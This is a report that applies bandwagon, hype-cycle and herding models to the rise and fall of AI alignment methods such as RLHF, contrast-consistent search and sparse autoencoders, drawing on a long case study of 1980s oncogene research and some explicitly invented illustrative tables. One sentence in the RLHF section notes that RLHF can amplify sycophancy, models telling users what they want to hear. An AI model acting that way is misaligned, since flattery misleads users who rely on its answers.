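# Scientific bandwagon and hype-cycle models applied to alignment methods

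## What counts as a boom and a correction in an alignment method?

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend, and on finding out whether they do. An alignment method is any technique for either purpose. There are so many that Arb Research's third annual survey of technical AI safety needed about 800 links.

A few alignment methods have attracted a rush of researchers and then a public reassessment. In this report, a boom is a fast rise in the number of people, projects and hopes attached to one method. A correction is a fall in what researchers expect of the method, in the effort they give it, or in both. Sociologists, economists and business analysts have proposed accounts of such episodes, mostly for other fields. No published study seems to have tested those accounts in full on alignment methods, so applying them to alignment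 is inference and has to start from what anyone can observe.

### How the methods work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better, so annotators compare pairs of answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers y is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a score 2 points higher gives about 88%. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they began with. Using the reward model in place of annotators saves money, as *Deep Learning for Physicists*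 (2026) explains, but it also reproduces their faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists labeller bias, a preference for long answers and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the things RLHF can amplify.

A linear probe is a much simpler tool. It is a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for labelled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit the weights to separate the two groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, points out that a probe finds only concepts that already have labels, and that it detects a correlation, so the model may not use the concept at all.

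Labels are unavailable for the questions where they would be most useful, those that people cannot judge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turn each yes-no question into a pair of statements, one answering "Yes" and one "No", and subtract the average activation of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" stand out less. They then fit a probe that gives the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the loss (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term penalises inconsistency between a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from achieving zero loss by answering 0.5 to everything, which now gives a loss of 0.25, while a pair such as 0.9 and 0.2 gives only 0.05. The hope is that a probe meeting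 these conditions will track truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the method's weakness: the most prominent feature left after the subtraction need not be the model's knowledge.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and a common hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. An SAE is a small two-layer network meant to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns the model's activations into a very long list that is almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Ideally, each entry matches a concept that a person can name. However, the rebuilt activations lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting an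 SAE with 16 million entries into GPT-4 reduced its text prediction to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Four quantities that "hype" runs together

People who call a method overhyped may be referring to any of four things: what people hope it will do (expectation), how much research it gets (effort), how widely people apply it (use), or how well it works (performance). These can move in opposite directions.

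Suppose a laboratory publishes a method called "paraphrase auditing", which involves asking a model the same question in twenty wordings and flagging the answer as suspect if the replies disagree. The numbers below are made up.

| | Teams calling it their main hope (of 20) | New papers that quarter | Products that run it | False answers caught (best simple rival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 70% (64%) |
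| Quarter 4 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 75% (76%) |
| Quarter 8 | 3 | 30 | 5 | 78% (80%) |

Between quarters 1 and 4, hopes rise sixfold while the method loses its lead because someone has tuned a simpler rival. The method itself catches more false answers than before. By quarter 8, most teams have given up hope, yet the number of papers has doubled because projects begun at the height of the enthusiasm are only now being published. Companies have also started to run the method because it is cheap and good enough. A historian would see a boom and a correction in the teams' plans, but a boom still under way in the paper counts.

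A 2025 report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team shows something like this separation. When the team tested SAEs as detectors of harmful requests, SAE probes did worse than linear probes, especially on unfamiliar data (performance). The team no longer thought SAEs would be a "game-changer" (expectation), and it was moving people off fundamental SAE research (effort). But it was keeping SAEs in its toolkit because it had found them useful for spotting flaws in datasets (use).

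### How to measure them

The most practical evidence of expectation is what teams write about their goals. In April 2024 the same Google DeepMind team named two main goals, scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. Comparing these with the 2025 report shows that the team changed its mind between the two dates. But stated goals are imperfect evidence of expectation, since a team may work on something it regards as a long shot. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website of Arb Research's survey, gives a "theory of change" for "pragmatic interpretability", an agenda that favours light tools such as probes over complete reverse-engineering. This summary is second-hand, and the reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them, so the researchers themselves might put it differently.

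Effort looks easier to measure, because one can count full-time staff, or papers or projects per quarter. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, used such counts for work on oncogenes, genes that can cause cancer. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987, a twelvefold rise in projects in four years. However, the agency's databank had no oncogene category before 1983, so the count starts when the label was introduced, some time after the work began. A different category with a longer record, the agency's spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, was already at $16.3 million in 1977 and took ten years to grow twelvefold.

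Counts can also suggest a correction that hasn't happened. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a tally of organisations and staff, one participant said the curve flattened in 2025 because it was only September and the rest of that year's organisations had not been founded yet. Another thought that dozens of organisations were missing. Arb Research relies on public information and acknowledges that it mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. Papers also appear some time after researchers decide what to work on, as in the invented case, so a quarterly count of papers dates a change of mind too late.

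Deployment in products is the natural measure of use, and by that measure RLHF stands apart from the other methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) calls it the predominant approach to aligning language models. Such statements are rough, since companies do not have to publish their training recipes and it is not always clear what counts as RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes one-stage variants, notably Direct Preference Optimization, that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. Over the same years, RLHF could appear to be declining if products built with these variants are excluded, and spreading if they are included. Use is also hard to separate from effort. Arb Research estimates that over 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", the adjustment of models by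 optimising their outputs, but these are largely the teams that prepare companies' models for release.

Measuring a method's performance requires a baseline, a simpler method to compare it with. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested on 113 datasets whether a practitioner who already had five standard ways to train a probe would do better by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that scores best on validation data, and only then looks at the test score. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked the SAE probe on 14 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, where the researchers had expected them to help.

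How a method compares with a baseline depends on the task and the baseline as much as on the method. Burns and colleagues reported that CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, 4 points better than the model's calibrated direct answers (67.2%) and 12.5 points worse than a probe trained with labels (83.7%). They treated the labelled probe as a ceiling, which is fair for a method meant for cases without labels, but for a user who has labels, it is a baseline that CCS fails to reach. In the comparison by Smith and colleagues, linear probes beat SAEs, but the team had used SAEs to find and clean up spurious patterns in its training data, which may have helped the probes.

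Researchers often use a convenient proxy for usefulness, which can mislead them for years. For SAEs, the proxy was how accurately the network reconstructs the activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied the 113-dataset study, warns that this score may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Sharkey and colleagues say the highest standard for an interpretability tool is a fair comparison on tasks that haven't been cherry-picked, and they find such comparisons relatively uncommon. Performance should be a check on the other quantities, but it may therefore be the one with the least data while a boom is building.

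### Three explanations and a plainer rival

In Fujimura's account of how scientists organise their work, a bandwagon exists when many people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem. A standardized package, which joins a theory to routine tools, makes this possible. It gives each laboratory "doable" problems, meaning problems that the laboratory can solve with its skills, money and time and that an audience wants solved.

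The hype cycle, a curve popularised by the research firm Gartner, describes how expectations of a technology rise from a trigger to a peak, fall into a trough, then recover along a slope to a plateau. On this view, a correction is a normal stage in a technology's life, and a recovery should follow.

Herding models begin with individuals who choose a topic or method because others have chosen it. In an information cascade, each newcomer sensibly ignores their own evidence and copies earlier choices, so a choice shared by many people may reflect very few independent judgements.

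Each of these explanations has to account for the evidence better than a simpler one, in which researchers tried a promising method, learned how good it was and adjusted. Suppose that a new method has a 10% chance of being transformative, worth 100 units to the field, and is otherwise worth 2, while the established alternative is worth 5. The new method's expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, so researchers should switch to it. When tested, a transformative method would give a disappointing result 10% of the time and an ordinary one 80% of the time. After a disappointing result, the chance that the method is transformative drops to about 1.4% and its expected value to 3.3, so researchers should switch back. Out of a hundred methods with these odds, about 73 would rise and then fall in popularity without any researcher making a mistake.

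Selection also makes a rise followed by a fall more common. Booms form around methods with striking early results, and some of those results are striking because of luck, so later results will disappoint on average even if no one exaggerated. Competent research on risky ideas therefore produces the same pattern, so the pattern cannot by itself show that researchers were following an irrational fashion.

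The SAE reassessment fits this reading well. Smith and colleagues wrote that the field's large investment was most justified by the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability. They did not consider their own negative result enough to change course, and did so only after parallel projects had found similar things. They also speculated that the field was by then "over-invested", but they made that judgement after the tests, and it does not imply that the investment was foolish when people made it.

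Still, if ordinary learning explains the correction, people should look for the disappointing result reasonably soon. Logistic regression, the baseline that did so well against SAE probes, is an old technique, and Kantamneni and colleagues remarked on how few negative results about SAEs they could find in an extensive literature. They did not study why. If an easy test was possible long before anybody ran it, fashion would explain the delay much better than ordinary learning, although a shortage of people to run the test could account for some of it.

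## How does a scientific bandwagon form?

In about a decade, oncogenes went from a specialist interest to the most popular explanation of cancer. Fujimura, a sociologist, wanted to know how laboratories with such different skills and interests came to agree on one approach so quickly. Through 1986, she interviewed scientists, technicians, students, research administrators and the managers of a biotechnology company, watched people work in university and company laboratories, attended tumour biology courses, and read journals, laboratory manuals and suppliers' catalogues.

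Fujimura treats science as a kind of work. A laboratory has staff with particular skills, particular machines and grants for particular projects, so researchers who change their minds about cancer also have to change many of these, which is expensive. Explaining a bandwagon therefore requires showing why so many people found the change affordable and worth making. Fujimura describes seven stages: cancer research before the 1970s, the invention of recombinant DNA tools (techniques for cutting and joining DNA from different organisms), the standardization of those tools, the oncogene theory, the marketing of theory and tools as one package, the decisions to "buy" it, and a snowball effect.

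### Tools that any laboratory could order

Before the mid-1970s, immunologists, hormone specialists, classical geneticists and many others studied cancer, mostly in whole cells or whole animals. Nobody had the technology to test a theory of cancer at the level of molecules. Molecular biologists played only a small part, because their methods worked on bacteria, viruses and other simple organisms.

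In 1973 molecular biologists joined DNA from a simple organism to DNA from an organism whose cells have nuclei, as human cells do. By 1977 they could insert such foreign DNA into bacteria, grow the bacteria to copy it, and read its sequence much faster than before. But only specialists could use these methods efficiently.

This changed as the specialists turned their know-how into recipes and products. Fujimura's example is the separation of DNA fragments by weight. Doing this with a centrifuge required what she calls "golden hands", and few people attempted experiments that depended on it. Once companies sold equipment for electrophoresis, which pulls the fragments through a gel with an electric current, such experiments flourished. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading centre of molecular biology, published a manual of cloning recipes in 1982. Researchers could order enzymes by post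 from private firms, and DNA samples from a non-profit collection that charged only for maintenance and shipping. The first automatic DNA synthesizer went on sale in 1981, and by 1984 there were seven more reliable models.

Sequencing DNA came to require much less skill. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for DNA sequencing, showed how easy his method was by describing a student who started with no experience of it. The student worked out about 1,000 bases (the "letters" of DNA) in seven months, then finished the rest of the molecule in another six and had his thesis. By 1986 a machine could do the sequencing, and its operator only needed to know which chemicals to put in.

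Cost matters so much in this account because most laboratories have fairly stable budgets and can make only small changes. Suppose that ten hypothetical laboratories can spare 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 months of staff time for a new method. If learning the method takes 9 months, two laboratories can adopt it. If manuals and mail-order materials cut that to 4 months, seven can, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether the method will explain cancer.

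### A theory that supplied the next experiment

Routine tools let biologists manipulate almost any gene, but biologists still needed a reason to choose one gene over another, which the oncogene theory gave them. The theory holds that normal cells contain genes, called proto-oncogenes, that can turn into cancer genes when something triggers them. Tumour virologists, who study viruses that cause tumours, and molecular biologists had been working on such genes separately. In 1983 the molecular biologist Robert Weinberg and his associates claimed that both groups had found the same class of genes.

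Supporters of the theory also said that it could unify older lines of research, since chemicals, radiation, hormones and viruses might all cause cancer by acting on these genes. Specialists in any of those subjects could therefore add oncogenes to their existing research. Fujimura describes a senior investigator who had long studied how radiation turns cultured cells cancerous. He sent his student to a nearby laboratory to learn the DNA techniques, and the two could then study whether radiation mutates or moves a proto-oncogene, or helps a viral oncogene enter the cell's DNA.

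Theory and tools together formed a standardized package that made problems doable. One researcher in an oncogene laboratory listed his steps to Fujimura: identify the protein involved, clone the gene associated with it, and sequence the gene. He said that money for sequencing was always available, and that the work might not solve the cancer problem but would give some information. Such a project is appealing because it almost certainly produces a result, though it is much less certain that the result will matter for the question that made the field attractive.

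The theory's supporters actively promoted the package. J. Michael Bishop, one of its leading figures, published a review in 1983 that suggested experiments linking oncogenes to evolutionary biology, medical genetics and epidemiology. Supporters set up an annual oncogene meeting in 1984. They also gave away their probes, pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One laboratory had a technician working full-time on sending out probes until it handed its stocks to a non-profit collection. People who ordered a probe also received the hypothesis built into it about which gene was worth looking for.

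These efforts reached many people who could not judge the evidence. One of Fujimura's interviewees described a promotional talk at a cell biology conference where most of the audience was awed but could not evaluate the problems in the data. This is one person's recollection of one talk, but it points to a general hazard of packages that spread easily between fields, since the newcomers they attract tend to know the least about their weaknesses.

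### Why each group joined

Tumour virologists needed a new line of research. The genes they had found in viruses caused cancer in laboratory animals and cultured cells, but nobody had traced naturally occurring human tumours to them. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main US funder of cancer research, had paid for most of this work since 1964 through a programme based on the idea that viruses cause many human cancers. An expert committee severely criticised the programme in 1974, and the institute's leaders decided to break it up in 1980. Moving to oncogenes in normal cells let virologists keep using much of their expertise and claim that their work was relevant to human cancer.

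The institute had a similar problem with Congress. Its director, Vincent DeVita, argued that the knowledge that led to oncogenes had justified the virus programme's cost of almost $1 billion. He also found oncogenes easy to promote. He told Fujimura that nobody in Congress understood the term "molecular genetics", but that he got a congressman's attention by saying they both carried genes believed to cause cancer.

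The package gave molecular biologists a way into a large, well-funded field. It gave students and new investigators clear experiments, skills that employers wanted and quick publications. Most oncogene researchers published two to fifteen articles a year. Large drug companies invested so that they would be ready if a product appeared, while firms that sold laboratory materials could profit without waiting for one. The founder of one such firm, Oncor, admitted in 1984 that no clear-cut link existed between oncogenes and clinical claims, and said he was gambling that one would appear. His immediate customers were basic researchers, who needed his products whether or not oncogenes proved clinically useful.

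The agreement was mostly about what to work on. A virologist short of funds, a student looking for a job and an official preparing for a budget hearing could all back the package without independently weighing the evidence for the theory.

### The snowball and its price

Fujimura judged that by 1984 the bandwagon sustained itself, and researchers joined primarily because it was a bandwagon. Earlier joiners had created grants, academic posts, cheap materials and a supply of trained people, all of which made joining more attractive to others. In the invented example, if the first seven laboratories train enough students and share enough materials to cut the time needed from 4 months to 2, nine of the ten can take part. A graduate student in immunology told Fujimura that his professor had pointed to the oncogene funding and told him to go for it. He did, reasoning that he could change later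 if the work turned out to be unimportant.

The number of oncogene projects funded by the National Institutes of Health rose twelvefold between 1983 and 1987, which is consistent with this account. Average funding per project also rose, from about $102,000 to about $159,000. But these figures don't distinguish scientists who changed their work from those who only changed how they described it. Fujimura found that the money encouraged people to frame their research problems in terms of oncogenes, and DeVita said that the $198 million his institute spent on molecular genetics in 1984 included funding for people who were "tripping on oncogenes but looking for something else".

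Oncogene research grew partly at the expense of other research. DeVita said in 1983 that his institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years, and that it would have to cut other work if oncogene research expanded, because he expected no increase in the budget. Fujimura adds that a flat budget must have left less money for other areas too. However, the chemotherapy cut began around 1977, before the oncogene boom had properly started, and DeVita said he had made it on scientific grounds because some of the work was no longer needed. The bandwagon may have made the cut easier to accept, but it can hardly explain all of it.

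A senior investigator complained to Fujimura that new assistant professors do more superficial science than they should. He said they have heavy departmental duties and need preliminary data to win a first grant, so they avoid the fundamental problems, which are very difficult, and add a small piece to a "well-plowed field". Another interviewee also saw a focus on short-term payoff but blamed the funders. Fujimura did not measure the quality of the papers, so these are two informed opinions, but they explain how a field could fill up with minor work while each person in it behaved sensibly.

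### What the account predicts

Fujimura's account implies several predictions, though she did not write it as a set of forecasts. The most distinctive is that people should enter a field when its tools become cheap, even if the evidence for its central claim is still weak. Her own case fits this prediction. In 1984 the journal *Science* still described the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers as circumstantial, though it was accumulating rapidly.

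That agreement is weak evidence for Fujimura's account, because she built the account from this case. The timing doesn't show why people joined, either. The cloning manual came out in 1982, and the claim that two lines of research had converged on the same genes followed in 1983, so someone who joined in 1984 could have been responding to the accessible tools, the exciting result or both. A proper test would need a field in which the tools became accessible long before or long after good evidence appeared. It would also help to study packages that nobody adopted, since Fujimura studied only a success.

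Fujimura's account also implies that, when explaining why they joined, early joiners should talk mainly about the scientific problem, and late joiners about grants, jobs and what everyone else is doing. This differs from an information cascade, where people copy a choice because they take it as a sign of quality. Fujimura's late joiners could privately doubt the theory and still join for the grants and jobs.

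If so, people should keep working on an approach after their expectations of it fall. Trained staff, machines and permanent posts remain after a disappointing result, and the people who depend on them have reasons to find another use for the approach. But a skill that is quick to learn and useful everywhere is also easy to take to another topic, which is what the immunology student was counting on. Routine tools may therefore tie researchers to an approach less strongly than expensive, specialised tools would, though Fujimura's evidence cannot show how strongly.

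Her account does not explain how a bandwagon declines, because her data end while the field was still growing. The snowball explains why growth leads to more growth, but nothing in the account stops it. The closest thing in her paper is the history of the virus programme, which lost its position after years of criticism, a hostile expert review and a reorganisation by its funder. Its scientists also had a new approach they could move to. She uses this history to explain why virologists joined the oncogene bandwagon, but does not develop it into a theory of how bandwagons end.

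Ilana Löwy's review *Joan H. Fujimura, Crafting science* found a related gap in Fujimura's 1996 book on the same research. Löwy admired the treatment of science as work, but noted that the clinic is practically absent from a book about cancer and that industry gets little attention. She thought the focus on the laboratory limited how far the conclusions would generalise. The omission matters especially for corrections, because the failure of an approach would be hardest to overlook in patients and products.

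Fujimura wrote that whether packages of theory and method matter as much in other bandwagons is "an empirical question". She added that other combinations, such as a problem and a method without a theory, might play the same role, and that researchers should compare bandwagons of different sizes. The popularity of sparse autoencoders, for example, is not enough to show that their software acted as a package.

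### What became of oncogene research

In 1984 *Newsweek* reported that scientists envisioned drugs that would specifically inhibit oncogenes, which an official of the American Cancer Society compared to using a rifle instead of a shotgun. Such drugs now exist, but some took a very long time to develop. RAS genes normally regulate cell growth, and mutated forms of one of them, KRAS, are especially important in pancreatic cancer. For decades drugmakers thought the mutated proteins "undruggable" because drugs would not stick to them, according to KPBS's *FDA approves landmark pancreatic cancer drug that's shown to improve survival* (2026).

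In August 2026, the US drug regulator approved daraxonrasib, a pill that blocks several forms of the RAS protein (FDA, 2026). In a randomised trial of 500 people whose pancreatic cancer had spread despite earlier treatment, median survival was 13.2 months with the pill and 6.7 months with standard chemotherapy. The manufacturer paid for the trial, and patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, but that knowledge is unlikely to explain a near doubling of survival. One cancer doctor told KPBS that the drug is a significant improvement but not a cure.

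Some biologists think the whole approach went wrong. Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto have argued since around 2000 that cancer begins when a breakdown in communication between cells disturbs the organisation of a tissue, and that mutations are mostly a consequence. Part of their evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cancer*, is that certain embryonic cells form tumours when researchers put them in adult tissue but become normal again in an early embryo. The cells themselves have not changed, so it is hard to see how a mutation could explain the difference.

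In *Why is it that despite signed capitulations, the war on cancer is still on?*, Sonnenschein and Soto (2017) collected statements by prominent scientists who had supported the genetic approach to cancer and now conceded that its results were disappointing. In one example, leading researchers and clinicians at a 2012 meeting concluded that for most cancers lasting remissions were rare and cures even rarer. Sonnenschein and Soto observed that laboratories nevertheless carried on as before. Their complaint resembles Fujimura's idea that commitments hold an approach in place.

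But this is weaker evidence of inertia than it looks, because the people at that meeting were judging treatments, and someone can be disappointed with treatments and still believe that mutations drive cancer. Harold Varmus, a former director of the NCI whom Sonnenschein and Soto also quote, acknowledged unsolved problems while still calling cancers diseases of the genome. Laboratories may have continued because of their commitments, or because they had good reasons to think the work was productive. Sonnenschein and Soto also promote a rival theory, so their reading of the quotations calls for some caution.

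In *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*, Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) use the field's own data against the genetic view. They point out that DNA sequencing has found supposedly cancer-causing mutations in many healthy tissues, and few or no consistent mutations in some tumours. They add that drugs aimed at such mutations have invariably been followed by relapse. They list "funding policies that follow crowd thinking" among the causes of the genetic view's dominance, which is close to accusing the field of herding, though they do not test it.

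Relapse can also count in favour of the genetic approach. Huang and colleagues accept that tumours sometimes become resistant to the drug imatinib through a mutation in the protein it targets. If a tumour has to change that protein to survive, the protein was important to it. This supports the choice of target in this disease, but it doesn't show that mutations explain cancer in general.

The approach has also changed as criticism and new data came in. Weinberg and Douglas Hanahan published a well-known list of the traits of cancer cells in 2000. In 2011 they added four more and emphasised the apparently normal cells that surround and assist a tumour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating oncogene research as an "explanatory framework", a set of hypotheses, methods and standards of evidence that researchers can extend without discarding it. On that view, studying tissues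 need not conflict with studying genes. The critics would disagree, because they believe the genetic account has the order of causes backwards.

Oncogene research has not fulfilled the hope that one molecular explanation might lead to a common cure, but work on the genes continued and some patients now live longer because of it. Most people who joined in 1984 could not have known how the research would turn out, and Fujimura found that many new researchers cared more about their careers than about finding a cure. A bandwagon can thus form for reasons that have little to do with whether an approach is right, and the approach can still turn out to be worth much of the effort. It is harder to say whether oncogenes deserved so much effort, because nobody knows what the neglected lines of cancer research would have produced with the same money.

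## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Fujimura explained how a boom grows but not how it ends. The hype cycle also covers the ending, and it predicts that expectations will partly recover after the disappointment. That recovery does not follow from Fujimura's account or from ordinary learning.

Jackie Fenn drew the curve in 1995, soon after she joined Gartner, a firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy. She had noticed that excitement about new technologies tended to rise and collapse in a similar way, and she described the pattern in a single research note. Clients then asked her at conferences whether she would update it. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019) write in *Opinion formation dynamics* that Gartner produces around 100 such charts a year, covering about 1,900 technologies.

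### A burst of hype plus a slower S-curve

Fenn plotted expectations against time and divided the curve into five phases. An "innovation trigger", such as a striking demonstration, attracts interest before anyone has shown that the technology will sell. Early successes then raise expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", far above what the technology can do. In the "trough of disillusionment", trials go badly and some companies give up. On the "slope of enlightenment", a smaller group works through second and third versions and learns what the technology is good for. On the "plateau of productivity", ordinary customers adopt the technology.

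The names of the stages are partly inspired by *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's allegory of a difficult journey to salvation. Fenn also drew on theories of long economic waves. Unlike those waves, which keep rising and falling, her curve levels off, so it is not really a cycle.

In *Mastering the Hype Cycle* (2008), Fenn and Mark Raskino explain the shape as a combination of two curves. One is a bell-shaped burst of enthusiasm and disappointment. The other is an S-curve of performance, which improves slowly at first, then steadily, then with diminishing returns. Steinert and Leifer drew the two curves and their sum in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), which shows how much depends on timing. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

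| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Maturity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Expectations** | **1** | **9** | **4** | **4** | **5** |
| Milder hype that fades slowly | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Maturity, as before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Expectations** | **1** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| Hype, as at first | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Maturity that stalls | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
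| **Expectations** | **1** | **9** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

At the top of the table, expectations peak at 9, fall to 4 and recover to 5. They recover in the last step because maturity gains 2 while hype loses only 1. With milder hype, expectations slip from 6 to 5 and stay there, because every later loss of hype coincides with an equal gain in maturity. There is no trough, although the technology improves exactly as before. If the technology stops improving after date 2, expectations fall back to 1.

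A peak, a trough and a recovery therefore appear only if hype fades quickly and the technology matures soon afterwards, and the general idea guarantees neither. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a paper about an earlier wave of AI research, notes that the literature has only sketched how the two curves interact. Predicting a trough requires estimating beforehand how fast hype will fade and how fast the technology will mature.

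Adding the curves also requires a common unit for hope and performance, and it leaves out competing methods. Paraphrase auditing, the invented method, lost most of its supporters while it was still improving, because a simpler method had overtaken it. An observer looking only at its S-curve would have expected a recovery. For research methods, the gap between a method and its best baseline would be a more sensible second curve.

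Sales figures alone cannot test the hype cycle either. Shi (2022) distinguishes it from diffusion models, which explain people's views of an innovation by who has already adopted it. The hype cycle is mostly about the expectations that lead to early adoption, so testing it properly requires a record of what people expected at the time, and such records are much rarer than sales figures.

### How often does the curve appear?

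In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's own technology data for evidence of hype cycles, in cases that included three energy technologies, and found inconsistencies in the reports. They suggested keeping the idea that expectations can peak and collapse, but not necessarily Gartner's model. This is sensible, because the inconsistencies could come from the technologies or from how Gartner's analysts recorded them.

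Venture capitalist Michael Mullany made a broader check in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), reviewing every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve, a
finding quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of his findings, adds that many technologies died out, others progressed while nobody was paying attention, and major ones went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream.

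Mullany argues that the curve seems plausible because of which technologies people remember. When people think about the technologies they use today, they recall that many were overhyped and later succeeded. They are much less likely to think of technologies that disappeared, since they don't use them, or of useful ones that never caused any excitement. As a result, recovery seems like the normal outcome.

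But Gartner's charts are a poor record of public expectations, which complicates any test that relies on them. Pollock and Williams, who study innovation at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed Fenn and other analysts for their book *After Hype*. The analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement. They combine market forecasts, briefings from sellers, conversations with clients and Google Trends, then argue with colleagues about the result. One analyst said as many as 400 people could help decide the positions on a chart.

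Some of the Gartner analysts' habits would distort a study of past charts. One analyst said that they never move a technology backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. Pollock and Williams found exceptions, such as two kinds of AI service that Gartner moved forward in 2023 and back in 2024, but the habit would still make progress along the curve look smoother than it was. Another analyst said that technologies now stay on the chart for at most three years, to make room for new ones. Under such a limit, a technology can disappear from the chart while it is doing well.

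Mullany's study is thus better evidence about how well Gartner predicts than about how hopes rise and fall. It does show that readers of the charts couldn't count on seeing a technology move from one end to the other. The charts also left out some technologies. An analyst admitted to Pollock and Williams that the smartphone was not on the chart, and Gartner now uses the case to train new analysts.

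In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not recover.

If rising again means the same as reaching widespread adoption, these two figures imply that about half of technologies fall into the trough. Out of 100 technologies, the 20 that complete the cycle are the four in ten that escape the trough, so about 50 must have fallen into it, and 30 of those never came out. The other 50 avoided the trough, many of them because they spread without large ups and downs. On these numbers, a technology that crashes is more likely to stay down than to recover, though a recovery would not be very surprising. The true share that completes the cycle may be lower,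 because a list of breakthroughs probably contains a higher proportion of successes than a list of everything people once had hopes for.

The curve fits these numbers badly, which is easy to miss because a believer can always say that a technology without a recovery is still in the trough. The predicted recovery is testable only if it has a deadline. For an alignment method, one could check whether researchers' expectations rise again within a stated period after a correction, without returning to the old peak, and whether the method's performance improved first. Ordinary learning gives no reason to expect that second rise unless somebody finds new evidence in the method's favour.

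### Models that generate the curve

Hashemi and colleagues take the shape of the hype cycle as given and look for a mechanism to explain why enthusiasm tends to collapse suddenly. They imagine a public pool of pieces of information about an innovation, and use the number of pieces to measure collective expectations. Every piece is favourable when it arrives. Experts repeatedly take out the piece that has waited longest and read it. If it is still favourable, they add a new favourable piece to the pool. If it has turned sceptical, they discard it.

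In the simplest version, a piece changes from favourable to sceptical once it has waited longer than a fixed time T, and never changes back. T represents the time it takes to discover an innovation's flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 new pieces arrive each week, the experts can read 10 a week, and T is 5 weeks. At first the experts return everything they read, so the pool grows by 2 a week. After 25 weeks it holds 50 pieces, which would take the experts five weeks to read. Pieces that arrive later will become sceptical before anyone reads them.

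But those pieces are at the back of the queue. The experts spend another five weeks on older, favourable pieces, and the pool grows to 60. They then reach the sceptical pieces and throw away 10 a week while only 2 arrive. The pool shrinks to 10 in a little over six weeks, whereas expectations took 30 weeks to build up. The drop of 50 equals T times the reading rate, as in Hashemi and colleagues' formula.

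The crash in week 30 became unavoidable in week 25, when the backlog reached five weeks of reading. The experts took five more weeks to reach the first piece affected, and expectations kept rising in the meantime. Nothing new happened to the innovation in week 30. Similarly, a sudden change of mood in a research field may have its cause in an earlier period, when hopes were still growing, rather than in a newly published decisive result.

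The model assumes the disappointment it is meant to explain, because every piece of information goes bad if it waits long enough, however good the innovation is. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the social side of the hype cycle and leave out the technology's maturity. They also stop after one rise and fall. If the example above continues, the experts are soon reading fresh, favourable pieces again, the pool starts to grow by 2 a week, and a second boom begins even though the innovation has not improved.

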